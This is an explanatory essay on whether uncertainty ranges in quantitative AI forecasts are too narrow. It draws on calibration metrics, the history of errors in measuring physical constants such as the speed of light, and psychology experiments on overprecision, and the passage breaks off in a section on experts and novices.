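# How overconfident are the uncertainty ranges in quantitative AI forecasts?

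## What an uncertainty range claims and how to tell whether it is too narrow

Most quantitative forecasts of artificial intelligence concern when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability or how much computation it will take to build them. Forecasters usually give an uncertainty range rather than a single number. The range has a low value and a high value, with a probability that the truth lies between them. A forecaster whose 90% range for some date runs from 2030 to 2060 puts a 90% chance on those years and, by the usual convention, 5% on earlier dates and 5% on later ones.

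People tend to state uncertainty ranges that are too narrow. Psychologists call this overprecision, to distinguish it from other kinds of overconfidence, such as an inflated view of one's own skill.

A range describes what a forecaster knows, so two people with different information can reasonably state different ranges for the same quantity. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review for the US Defense Department, treats a probability as a degree of belief, with no correct probability in the world to compare it with. An observer can, however, check a forecaster's record over many judgements. If a statement given a 70% chance turns out false, that alone does not discredit the judgement, but if only 25 of 10,000 independent statements given a 70% chance prove true, something is wrong with the forecaster's judgement.

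Calibrated 90% ranges miss one time in ten, so a single miss is unremarkable. If a forecaster's 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time, a miss is five times as likely as it would be from a calibrated forecaster, and a hit is a little over half as likely. One outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether a forecaster is overconfident, unless the true value falls extremely far outside the range. Thorarinsdottir (2021) goes further in the lectures *Forecast evaluation I*, stating that one forecast and one observation cannot show calibration at all.

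### Coverage, calibration and the surprise index

Suppose two forecasters each state 90% ranges for the final cost of ten building projects, in millions of dollars. The figures are invented.

| Project | Final cost | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 40–50 | 38–48 |
| 2 | 59 | 62–72 (miss) | 47–57 (miss) |
| 3 | 33 | 25–35 | 26–36 |
| 4 | 94 | 80–90 (miss) | 88–98 |
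| 5 | 55 | 51–61 | 42–52 (miss) |
| 6 | 31 | 33–43 (miss) | 23–33 |
| 7 | 79 | 70–80 | 68–78 (miss) |
| 8 | 19 | 18–28 | 11–21 |
| 9 | 56 | 45–55 (miss) | 51–61 |
| 10 | 91 | 90–100 | 80–90 (miss) |

Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value. Here it is six out of ten, or 60%, for both forecasters. Calibration is how closely coverage matches the stated probability, which here is 90%, so both forecasters are poorly calibrated.

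Ten ranges are a small sample. If a forecaster were calibrated and the ten outcomes were independent, four or more misses would occur about 1.3% of the time, which is fairly strong evidence against both forecasters' calibration. Two or more misses would occur 26% of the time, so 80% coverage on ten projects would have been almost no evidence of overconfidence.

Whether the outcomes are independent matters as much as how many there are. If a doubling in the price of steel pushes four projects over budget, the four misses reflect a single mistake. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn of a similar problem in experiments that ask many people a few questions, where a handful of deceptive questions can mislead nearly everyone and distort the result. If a thousand forecasters each give a range for the same event, there is still only one outcome to check the ranges against.

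Researchers also use a stricter test, the surprise index. They ask people for extreme percentiles, usually the 1st and 99th, and measure the percentage of true values that fall outside them. The ideal is 2%, but the index was commonly between 20% and 50% in the early experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed.

We can compute the surprise index for the two cost forecasters if we assume each had a normal, bell-shaped curve in mind. The spread of a normal curve is usually measured by its standard deviation, and about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the middle. A 90% range spans about 3.3 standard deviations, so a range 10 million wide implies a standard deviation of about 3 million and puts the 1st and 99th percentiles about 7.1 million from the middle. Two of the ten costs fall outside those percentiles for the first forecaster and one does for the second, which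 gives surprise indices of 20% and 10%. However, ten projects are far too few to measure the index well when its ideal value is 2%.

### Errors of width and errors of centre

Both forecasters have 60% coverage, but their ranges are wrong in different ways. Two costs fell below the first forecaster's ranges and two fell above, and the errors, measured from the middle of each range, average zero. These ranges are centered correctly but too narrow. The second forecaster's four misses were all costs above the range. On average, the final cost was 4 million above the middle of the range, and the costs varied around that average by no more than the ranges allow. Raising all ten ranges by 4 million, without widening them, would make them cover every project. Correcting the first forecaster's ranges for their average error would leave coverage at 60%, because that error is zero.

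Advising the second forecaster to widen their ranges would be wrong, even though both forecasters look overprecise from the coverage figure alone.

The direction of the misses usually shows whether ranges are too narrow or off-centre, but not always. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, showed that outcomes can pile up at both extremes of the forecast because of conditional bias, an error of centre that changes with circumstances. Weather forecasters commonly read this pattern as too little spread. Similarly, a cost estimator who guesses too low for tunnels and too high for schools will miss on both sides, and the pooled record will look as if the ranges were too narrow. Splitting the record into tunnels and schools would expose the problem but leave fewer ranges in each group.

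### Why wider is not always better

Coverage is also easy to game. A forecaster could reach exactly 90% by giving nine ranges from zero to a trillion dollars and a tenth range that is certain to miss.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that forecasters should state the narrowest ranges they can while staying calibrated. They use a simulation to show why both conditions are needed. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer draws a number representing the current state of the weather, then an outcome scattered around it. One forecaster knows the state and uses it. Another ignores it and always states the long-run spread of outcomes. Both pass the standard calibration check, though the second forecaster's ranges are about 40% wider and contain no information about the current state. A third forecaster picks randomly each round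 from three faulty forecasts, one too high, one too low and one too spread out, and also passes almost perfectly because the faults cancel over the whole run.

The interval score deals with the width problem by putting width and misses into one number, where lower is better. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain it for forecasts of COVID-19 deaths:

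score = (high value − low value) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the range)

Here α is the probability that the forecaster assigns to outcomes outside the range. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so the penalty is 20 points for each unit by which the outcome misses the range. If the outcome falls inside the range, the second term is zero.

In project 2, the first forecaster stated 62–72 and the actual cost was 59. The width is 10 and the miss is 3, so the score is 10 + 20 × 3 = 70. A range of 50–75 would have scored 25. A range of 0–200 would have contained the actual cost but scored 200, much worse than the range that missed.

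The average over all ten projects shows the effect that different corrections would have had. An outcome exactly on the edge of a range counts as inside it.

| | First forecaster: coverage | First forecaster: average score | Second forecaster: coverage | Second forecaster: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges as stated (10 wide) | 60% | 30 | 60% | 24 |
| Moved up by 4 | 60% | 48 | 100% | 10 |
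| Widened to 17 | 90% | 18 | 100% | 17 |
| Widened to 40 | 100% | 40 | 100% | 40 |

Widening helps the first forecaster up to a point and then hurts. Because of the multiplier, stretching a range by half a unit at each end adds 1 point to the score every time but saves 10 points whenever the outcome would still have missed. This improves the average score only while more than one range in ten misses, so a forecaster who wants a good score has good reason to state an honest 90% range. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, a 2025 paper on data-driven models, prefers the score to plain coverage for a similar reason, which is that padding a range no longer makes it look better.

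Bracher and colleagues also recommend separating the penalties for outcomes above the range from those for outcomes below it. The two penalties are equal for the first forecaster, but the second forecaster's penalty comes entirely from one side, which suggests that the range is centred in the wrong place.

Using the interval score involves a choice about how much a bad miss should count. Its penalty grows in proportion to how far the outcome falls outside the range. The older logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so its penalty for a confident miss has no limit. Bracher and colleagues give an example in which the two scores disagree. One forecast of a count has an average of 60 and a wide spread, another has an average of 80 and a narrower spread, and the count turns out to be 190. The second forecast does better on a version of the interval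 score that combines several ranges, because it was nearer, while the first does better on the logarithmic score, because its wider spread gave 190 a higher probability. They concede that the logarithmic score may be the better choice when a single misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

### Normalised errors and heavy tails

Counting hits treats a near miss and a large miss the same. The normalised error measures how large the miss was relative to the stated uncertainty. It is the distance between an estimate and the later or true value, divided by the uncertainty the forecaster stated at the time. For project 4, the first forecaster's middle value was 85, the cost was 94 and the implied standard deviation was about 3, so the normalised error is about 3.

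If stated uncertainties are right, normalised errors scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The first forecaster's errors scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.8, which suggests the ranges were a little over half as wide as they should have been. The second forecaster's errors average 1.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 around that average. Because the units cancel, normalised errors can be compared across quantities as different as the mass of a particle and the demand for electricity. *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) used them to compare errors in physical measurements with errors in population and energy projections.

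If normalised errors follow a normal curve, an error of five standard deviations or more should occur about once in 1.7 million cases. A distribution has heavy tails when large errors are far more common than that. The Cauchy curve is an extreme example. It looks much like a normal curve in the middle, but when the middle halves of the two curves are matched, about one case in twelve on the Cauchy curve lies beyond the normal curve's five-standard-deviation mark. Bailey (2016) found in *Not Normal* that errors in published scientific measurements often come close to a Cauchy curve.

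Heavy tails make it harder to correct ranges that are too narrow. The 99% range is about 1.6 times as wide as the 90% range in a normal distribution, but ten times as wide in a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails. A forecaster who learns from experience how much to widen 90% ranges, and widens 99% ranges by the same factor, may still leave the 99% ranges much too narrow.

### Computing power and dates

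AI forecasts add two complications, the first of which concerns computing power. Researchers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. Forecasters are so uncertain how much training compute advanced AI would need that they state their estimates in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that even the inputs to these estimates, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, span orders of magnitude.

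Suppose a forecaster's best guess is 10^30 FLOP, with a 90% range from 10^28 to 10^32. On an ordinary scale, the values below the best guess would fill only the bottom 1% of that range. In powers of ten, the range is 30 plus or minus 2, and a miss by a factor of ten counts the same in either direction.

Powers of ten also suit these estimates because the estimates are made by multiplying uncertain factors together. Suppose there are three factors, each with a 90% range that extends a factor of ten either way. The 90% range for their product extends a factor of about 54 either way if the errors are independent and roughly normal in powers of ten, but a factor of 1,000 if all three errors share one cause. An assumption about independence, which a reader may never notice, can therefore change the width of the final range more than any of the inputs.

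In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives. Timelines are usually skewed to the right, meaning that the late side stretches much further than the early side. This is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose advanced AI needs a million times more compute than today's largest training runs, and the available compute grows tenfold every two years. The wait is then 12 years. If compute instead grows tenfold every year, the wait is 6 years, and if it grows tenfold every four years, the wait is 24. Doubling the growth rate therefore shortens the wait by 6 years, while halving it adds 12. Also, an event that has not yet happened cannot have a date in the past, but there is no limit to how late it may come, and a forecaster may reserve some probability for never. Percentiles therefore describe a timeline better than "twelve years, give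 or take", and the early and late ends need to be checked separately.

### An event that happens once

Nobody can yet draw up a table like the one of ten projects for AI timelines. Forecasters have stated many ranges for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define mainly as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. But the arrival of AGI is a one-time event that has not yet been scored, and when it happens, it will supply only one outcome against which to check all of those ranges. Evidence on whether they are too narrow has to come from elsewhere.

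The longest records come from other fields. Physicists, demographers and energy analysts have published estimates with uncertainties for decades, and these can be checked against later values. However, these records cannot show whether AI is more or less predictable than, say, the demand for oil.

Short-range AI forecasts, such as predictions of next year's benchmark scores, don't directly test how well people forecast AI over longer periods. Sarma and colleagues caution that someone may be well calibrated on a precise question about a benchmark but badly calibrated on when machines will match general human intelligence.

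Some parts of a long-range model can also be checked early. A model that projects the arrival of AGI from computing power needs a figure for how fast computing power grows, which can be compared with actual growth each year. If actual growth falls outside the modeller's range, that range was too narrow or in the wrong place. But growth within the range doesn't test the harder assumption, which is how much computing power AGI requires.

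Finally, forecasts can conflict. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a survey question can move the estimated date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of the target stays the same, so a range that ignores the effect of wording leaves out a known source of error. And if one forecaster's 90% range for an event ends before another's begins, at least one of the ranges must miss the actual date. Two calibrated forecasters would disagree this way at most one time in five. Ranges that do not overlap are therefore evidence of miscalibration even before the event, though they do not show which forecaster is wrong.

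## Physical measurements checked against later values

Physicists usually publish a measurement with a standard deviation. If they report the speed of light as 299,774 ± 6 kilometres per second and errors follow a normal curve, the true speed has a 68% chance of lying within 6 kilometres per second of that figure. Later experiments tend to be more precise, so researchers can treat their results as the true values when checking whether the earlier uncertainties were large enough.

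Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) made the best-known check of this kind in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986. They plotted measurements of the speed of light by year and compared reported values of other constants with the correct ones. They also examined recommended values, the best estimates that reviewers or committees derive from the available experiments. According to the philosopher Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* (2022), the uncertainties of the recommended values kept shrinking, but new values often fell outside the earlier ranges. For individual measurements, according to Jeng's review *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, Henrion and Fischhoff found the stated uncertainties too small for every constant but one.

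Isaac attributes the jumps to systematic error, which pushes every reading in an experiment the same way. Henrion and Fischhoff give the example of Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which turned out 15 years later to be wrong by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because Millikan had used a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. Repeating the experiment with the same figure would have reproduced the error. Physicists can estimate random error from the scatter of their readings, but they can allow for a systematic error only if they suspect it exists. In another of Henrion and Fischhoff's examples, six measurements made before 1973 of a parameter describing an asymmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well. More accurate measurements since then differ from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and they knew of no explanation in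 the experimental procedures.

### The speed of light

The figures below come from Isaac and from Bokulich and Bocchi's account of the same research, *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*. The last column is the normalised error, measured from the modern value of 299,792.458. A minus sign means the figure was too low.

| Experimenter or reviewer | Year | Speed of light (km/s) | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
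| Rosa and Dorsey | 1907 | 299,710 ± 30 | −2.7 |
| Mercier | 1924 | 299,700 ± 30 | −3.1 |
| Michelson | 1927 | 299,796 ± 4 | +0.9 |
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 | −3.1 |
| Anderson | 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 | −1.4 |
| Hüttel | 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 | −2.1 |
| Anderson | 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 | −1.2 |
| Birge (recommended value) | 1942 | 299,776 ± 4 | −4.1 |
| Essen | 1947 | 299,793 ± 9 | +0.1 |
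| Bergstrand | 1949 | 299,796 ± 2 | +1.8 |
| Aslakson | 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Bergstrand | 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | +1.0 |

Michelson's 1927 figure for the speed of light was correct to within its stated uncertainty. The four measurements from 1935 to 1941 were all between 16 and 22 km/s too low, so for a while physicists' estimates got worse as evidence accumulated. The value that the physicist Raymond Birge compiled and recommended had the largest error relative to its stated uncertainty. Birge was impressed that different methods agreed, and he gave the value a smaller uncertainty than any of the four measurements had. Averaging reduces independent errors but does not remove an error that all the measurements share.

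Eight results, from six investigators using four methods, agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated uncertainties implied. Birge's explanation, given in 1957, was that an experimenter whose first results are far from the accepted value searches for faults in the apparatus until a result comes close to it. Birge had also contributed to the problem by calculating the ±6 on the 1935 measurement after separating "good" readings from "bad" ones. The standard deviation of all the readings was 13.3, which would have put the modern value less than 1.5 standard deviations away.

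The correction came partly from people who used the speed of light in radar work. British engineers who guided aircraft by radar during the Second World War found that the official value gave systematically wrong distances. Carl Aslakson found the same discrepancy while adapting an American radar system for surveying. After checking other possible causes, he used surveyed distances to calculate a speed of 299,792.4 km/s.

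*Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) plots the recommended values of Planck's constant since 1941 and finds several successive pairs whose error bars do not overlap. Newell, who chaired the committee that recommends values of the constants, reported that in the 2014 revision two kinds of experiment gave values for the proton's radius more than five standard deviations apart.

The 1986 recommended values look better. When Taylor and Cohen (1990) reviewed them in *Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, new experiments had made the uncertainties five to seven times smaller, and the values had moved by less than two of the 1986 standard deviations. But four years is a short test, since it took 13 years for a measurement to clearly contradict the speed of light that Birge first suggested in 1934 (299,776 ± 4 km/s).

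### Bailey's 41,000 measurements

A few famous constants are too small a sample to show how common such errors are, but Bailey collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Each quantity had at least five independent measurements with clearly stated uncertainties. The nuclear and particle physics results came from standard reference tables, and the medical results came from Cochrane reviews, which pool clinical trials. Bailey also included interlaboratory studies, in which many laboratories measure the same thing, such as a mass standard or a contaminated sample, without knowing the expected answer or one another's results.

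For most of these quantities nobody has an independent true value, so Bailey compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the measured values and u₁ and u₂ are their standard deviations. For example, Birge's 1942 and Aslakson's 1949 values for the speed of light differ by 16.4. Their combined uncertainty is √(4² + 2.4²), or about 4.7, so z is 3.5. If the stated uncertainties are right and errors are normally distributed, 95% of pairs should have a z below 1.96.

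The table shows the value of z that covers 95% of the pairs in each field. Dividing that value by 1.96 gives a widening factor. Multiplying the stated uncertainties by this factor would give 95% coverage.

| Data | Pairs with z above 1 | Pairs with z above 5 | z that covers 95% | Widening factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 32% | 0.00006% | 1.96 | 1.0 |
| Stable particles | 31% | 0.7% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
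| Medicine | 47% | 2.0% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Particle physics | 41% | 2.4% | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 3.3% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Physical constants | 42% | 7.8% | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Interlaboratory studies | 58% | 12% | 9.0 | 4.6 |

The stable particles are a subset of the particle physics data. Bailey expected them to do well because they are often easier to study.

Outside the interlaboratory studies, small disagreements are only somewhat more common than they should be, but large ones are thousands of times too common. Bailey fitted the data with Student-t curves, a family that includes the normal and Cauchy curves. Each curve has a scale, σ, which sets the width of the middle and should be 1 if the stated uncertainties are right, and a second parameter, ν (nu), which sets the weight of the tails. ν is infinite for a normal curve and 1 for a Cauchy curve. Far from the centre, the chance of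 exceeding a given z falls roughly as 1/z^ν.

For nuclear physics, the best fit has a σ of 0.90 and a ν of about 2. Particle physics has a σ of 1.05 and a ν of 2.75, and medicine has a σ of 1.18 and a ν of 3.3. Only the interlaboratory studies, with a σ of 1.62 and a ν of 1.64, have both heavy tails and a middle that is much too wide. With a ν of 2, disagreements twice as large are only about four times as rare. The nuclear data come close to this, since 3.3% of pairs have a z above 5 and 0.9% have one above 10. On a normal curve, going from 5 to 10 would make disagreements more than 10^16 times as rare.

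The widening factor for nuclear physics rises from about 1.2 for a 68% range (estimated from the fitted curve) to 2.0 for a 95% range and a little under 4 for a 99% range. Someone who checked only the 68% ranges would conclude that nuclear physicists' stated uncertainties are almost perfect.

Hanson (2007) reached a similar result by a different method in *Lessons about likelihood functions from nuclear physics*. He compared 99 measurements of the lifetimes of five subatomic particles with the values since adopted by the Particle Data Group, which compiles such results. The root-mean-square error was about twice the stated error. However, the middle half of the errors spanned a range only 1.36 times as wide as the stated errors implied, so much of the excess came from a few large misses. The best-fitting Student-t curve, which has heavier tails than a normal curve, had ν = 2.6 ± 0.9. The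 odds in its favour over a normal curve were about 55,000 to 1, but they fall to 42 to 1 without one measurement of the neutron's lifetime that was 9.5 standard deviations off.

Bailey's method compares measurements with one another, so it can't detect an error they share. The four low values for the speed of light differ from one another by less than their stated uncertainties, and comparing them in pairs would not reveal that they are all too low. Bailey therefore treats past agreement as giving only a lower bound on how heavy the tails are.

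### Why large errors are so common

If every physicist understated the uncertainty by half, normalised errors would follow a normal curve twice as wide, without heavy tails. Selective publication isn't enough to explain heavy tails either. Bailey estimates that, if errors were normal, millions of studies would have to be rejected for each false five-standard-deviation result published.

Heavy tails arise when most stated uncertainties are about right but a few are much too small. In Hanson's explanation, each experiment's errors are normal, but the true standard deviation is an unknown multiple of the stated one. Averaging the normal curves over a plausible spread of multiples gives exactly a Student-t curve. A ν of 3 corresponds to multiples that average 1.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Shlyakhter used a similar model for errors in projections.

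Bailey suggests that the multiples vary so much because of how physicists look for hidden errors. They change the conditions of an experiment, such as the time, place or instrument, and see whether the result changes. A check is more likely to expose a larger error, but it cannot expose one whose cause stays the same throughout. In Bailey's model, ν rises with the number of independent checks, so values of 2 or 3 imply there are very few. Experiments on the same quantity share apparatus, methods, theory and sometimes people, so a long list of checks may amount to only two or three independent ones.

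Some causes of error are also very hard to imagine in advance. Nobody running the Large Electron Positron collider (LEP), near Geneva, considered for its first five years that local trains might affect its measurements of a particle's mass. Current leaking from the electric railway flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbed its magnetic field. In 1996, Germany's national measurement institute published a value for the gravitational constant that was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one. It took eight years to trace the error to a plausible but wrong assumption about one component. Other errors are plain blunders, such as one laboratory's report that a water sample's radioactivity was 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true value was about 31.

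Expectations also affect results, as Birge suspected. Jeng recounts that in 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron for which their theory predicted a value of 1. They got 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is roughly 2. The physicist Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated the work and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

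The one exception among Henrion and Fischhoff's constants fits this explanation. It was the ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, and experimenters knew it should equal 1 if all the calibrations were correct. Their results clustered so closely around 1 that, given the stated uncertainties, such good agreement had only a 1 in 200 chance of occurring.

This can happen even when experimenters are honest. *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007) examines published distances to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a neighbouring galaxy, which bunched too tightly around a popular value. To make such an estimate, an investigator must choose sources for the inputs, which optional corrections to apply and a reasonable way to trim the data, and can easily make choices that lead back to the popular value without noticing. Forecasters who model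 AI progress have at least as much freedom, and they can usually see what other forecasters have concluded.

One remedy is to hide the answer until the analysis is finished. Jeng describes a group that seemed to have found the fractional electric charges expected of free quarks, with values very close to one third of the electron's charge. The group then added a random number to its data and redid the calculations without knowing the number. When it removed the number, the charges came out at 0.19 and 0.25, which matched no major theory.

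The laboratories in Bailey's interlaboratory studies do not know the expected value, which similarly protects their results from being influenced by it. These studies show the widest disagreements in the table. This may mean that expectations make published results in other fields look more consistent than they are, although the studies also include routine work by commercial laboratories. National laboratories comparing important measurement standards did better, but still needed a widening factor of 2.9. The statistician Youden had already noted in *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961) that differences between laboratories were almost always a large multiple of the stated error.

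### Does the comparison with AI forecasts hold?

In most respects, AI forecasters have a harder task than physicists measuring the speed of light. The speed of light does not change, and anyone with the equipment can measure it again in a different way. A wrong value eventually causes practical problems, as it did for the radar engineers. The date when AGI arrives depends on what companies and governments do before then, and a forecaster who is wrong may not find out for years.

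Bailey's data offer some evidence that this kind of feedback matters. Leading national laboratories share their methods and regularly compare their measurements of physical standards such as length and mass. For the six most active laboratories, ν was about 10, so the tails were far lighter than in most of the data. The same laboratories' chemical measurements, such as the amount of mercury in salmon, had a ν of about 2, so good scientists and careful institutions are evidently not enough to prevent large errors. The chemistry may be harder, though, and laboratories that share methods can also share mistakes.

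AI forecasts also involve less of the kind of uncertainty that people estimate well. Hanson thinks physicists' estimates of random error are probably reliable because they can measure the scatter directly, whereas estimates of systematic error often rest on judgement. In a long-range AI forecast, most of the uncertainty comes from assumptions, such as how much computing power AGI requires, and collecting more data of the same kind does little to reduce it.

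These differences suggest that AI forecasters' ranges need more widening than physicists' do. But the two kinds of range do not always mean the same thing. According to Isaac, the international guide on measurement uncertainty requires scientists to justify each part of their stated uncertainty, and rejects adding a large arbitrary amount for causes nobody has thought of. Scientists who follow it may well expect the true value to fall outside their ranges more often than the stated probability implies.

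Grégis describes a dispute among physicists over whether those who set the recommended values of physical constants should favour safety or precision. One critic, Bender, wanted a stated uncertainty to be a safe claim about accuracy. The physicists responsible for the constants, including Barry Taylor, emphasised long-term progress through correcting errors. They have a good argument, since a generous uncertainty can hide the disagreement that would have exposed a mistake. But a forecaster advising a government has a different purpose, and a range that leaves out unknown causes would mislead the reader. The physics factors are most relevant to AI ranges that come straight from a model, with no allowance for the model being wrong. Applying them to a range that a forecaster has already widened by judgement would correct for the same problem twice.

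The factor of 3.7 for physical constants also comes from only seven quantities, and 89 of the 320 measurements are of the gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure. Leaving those 89 out raises ν from 1.8 to 3.2. *Bayesian model selection* (2021) shows that most laboratories' uncertainties for the gravitational constant cannot account for the spread of results, even though each laboratory tried to include every source of error it could identify. Physicists who combine conflicting results sometimes multiply all the uncertainties by a common factor until the results are consistent. For the gravitational constant, *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) gives a 95% range of 2.2 to 4.6 for that factor. Since the factor is this uncertain even for a single quantity that physicists have measured many times, it is unrealistic to expect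 a precise one for AI forecasts.

Heavy tails are also common in recent data. Much of Henrion and Fischhoff's evidence predates modern methods of estimating uncertainty, but 93% of Bailey's interlaboratory measurements were less than 16 years old. Removing results from before 2000 did not lighten the tails in most fields. The main exception was stable particles, where ν rose from about 3.5 to 7.6. More than a third of the newer measurements came from two very similar experiments, so some of that improvement may reflect shared errors.

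A bigger difficulty in applying these results to AI forecasts is that physicists try to be precise. In the nuclear data, a new measurement typically has half the uncertainty of the best previous one, so small effects that earlier experimenters could ignore begin to matter. Bailey found that nuclear lifetime measurements with stated uncertainties below 0.5% had a σ of 1.89, compared with 1.04 for less precise ones. AI forecasters' ranges often span decades or several orders of magnitude, and widening them by a factor from physics can give absurd results. If a forecaster's 95% range for the training compute of advanced AI is 10^28 to 10^32 FLOP, widening it by a factor of 3.7 on a log scale gives roughly 10^23 to 10^37. The lower end is far below the compute that developers have already used to train existing models.

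## Experiments in which people state ranges

Physicists can base part of a stated uncertainty on the scatter of their readings. Psychologists test how well people do with judgement alone by asking for ranges on questions with known answers, such as the population of a country or the year of Mozart's birth. One session can produce hundreds of ranges, which the researchers can score immediately.

### Alpert and Raiffa's students

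Much of this research follows Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which circulated as a draft from 1969 and appeared in print in 1982. Their subjects were students in Harvard Business School courses who knew the basics of decision analysis. For each of ten quantities, the students stated a median, a range that should contain the true value half the time, and a low and a high extreme. Alpert and Raiffa described the extremes differently to four groups, and Lichtenstein and colleagues tabulated the results.

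| Extremes requested | True values outside them | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 46% | 2% |
| 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles | 40% | 0.2% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | 47% | 0% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high values | 38% | not defined |

The requested probability seems to have had little effect on how wide people made their ranges. Students who gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible missed the true value nearly half the time, about as often as students who gave 98% ranges.

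Alpert and Raiffa gave three more groups feedback after ten questions and advised them, "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (A fractile is a percentile written as a fraction.) On ten new questions, the combined surprise index for two of these groups fell from 39% to 23%, still far above 2%.

Before the feedback, the same two groups' 50% ranges contained the true value 33% of the time. If errors followed a normal curve, the 50% ranges should have been 1.6 times as wide and the 98% ranges 2.7 times as wide. This factor grows towards the tails, as in Bailey's physics data. But the nuclear physicists' ranges were nearly right near the middle of the distribution, while the students' were too narrow there too.

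Having relevant data does not necessarily help. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment in which Brown gave 31 people detailed historical figures for 14 quantities. For example, people estimating the consumer price index for December 1970 could see its value for every quarter from March 1962 to June 1970. The surprise index was still 42%. For 11 of the quantities, a range from the historical minimum to the historical maximum would have contained the true value. The other three followed steady trends that, if extended, would have come close to it.

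Telling people to check their ranges can backfire. Hession and McCarthy urged 37 graduate students to make sure that their 50% ranges held half the probability. The check usually led the students to narrow the range, and the surprise index was 47%.

### How much of the effect comes from the method?

A researcher who picks trivia questions by hand may pick too many with unexpected answers, which would make almost anyone look overconfident. The choice of questions does affect the results. Selvidge asked people about their own group, such as how many of the 500 people answering a questionnaire preferred Scotch to bourbon, and found a surprise index of only 10%. Alpert and Raiffa's students had a surprise index of 17% on two questions of this kind, much lower than on all ten questions together.

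Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, chose American cities at random to avoid hand-picking questions. They asked 594 people online about household income, commuting times, education, house prices and temperatures in these cities. For the income of a random household, for example, participants divided their probability among a set of income bands. They earned more for accurate answers. People were overprecise in all five areas, and their confidence was on average about 10 percentage points higher than their accuracy. This figure averages the gap for each person's most likely band, their two most likely bands and so on, so it is not directly comparable with the coverage of a 90% range. It is still far smaller than the typical shortfall of 30 to 60 points when people state 90% ranges.

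Part of the difference probably comes from the response format. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked people for ranges on questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. The correct answers fell inside the ranges much less often than people expected, but people were far less overconfident when they chose between two answers. When people gave the low and high ends in response to separate questions, their ranges contained the correct answer more often but were still too narrow.

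Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards found an even larger effect of format in an earlier experiment. People who stated percentiles had a surprise index of 34%. Others judged the probability that the true value exceeded a given number, such as 25 million for the population of Canada, and their surprise index was only 5%. Each group had just seven to nine people, and people may have picked up clues to the answers from the numbers in the questions. Murphy and Winkler found the opposite pattern in two experiments with weather forecasters. Those who stated ranges were better calibrated than those who gave probabilities for fixed ranges.

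Random noise can also make people look overprecise. Suppose someone's 90% ranges have the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. If errors follow a normal curve, the narrow ranges contain the truth 59% of the time and the wide ones 99% of the time. Overall coverage is 79%, because the wide ranges gain less coverage than the narrow ones lose. But judgement would have to be very erratic for noise alone to reduce coverage to 50%. For example, half the ranges could have almost no width and the rest could be twice as wide as they should be. Soll and Klayman concluded that noise contributes to the effect but that the main cause is ranges that are systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be.

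Researchers can also test whether the format is responsible by not asking for ranges or probabilities. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* (2013), Mannes and Moore asked people for single estimates, with different penalties for guessing too high and too low. Someone who loses more by guessing too high should guess lower, and should adjust more the less they know. People adjusted too little given how much they actually knew, which implies that they were too sure of their first guess.

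Overprecision occurs even when questions are not hand-picked and people are not asked for ranges, but both factors affect its size. Experiments that ask for a 90% range on a trivia question probably exaggerate how badly people judge uncertainty. They are still relevant to AI forecasts because many AI forecasters publish this kind of range.

### Experts and novices

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested whether people are better calibrated about subjects they know well. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals to give 90% ranges for the same 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group acted as experts on one half and novices on the other.

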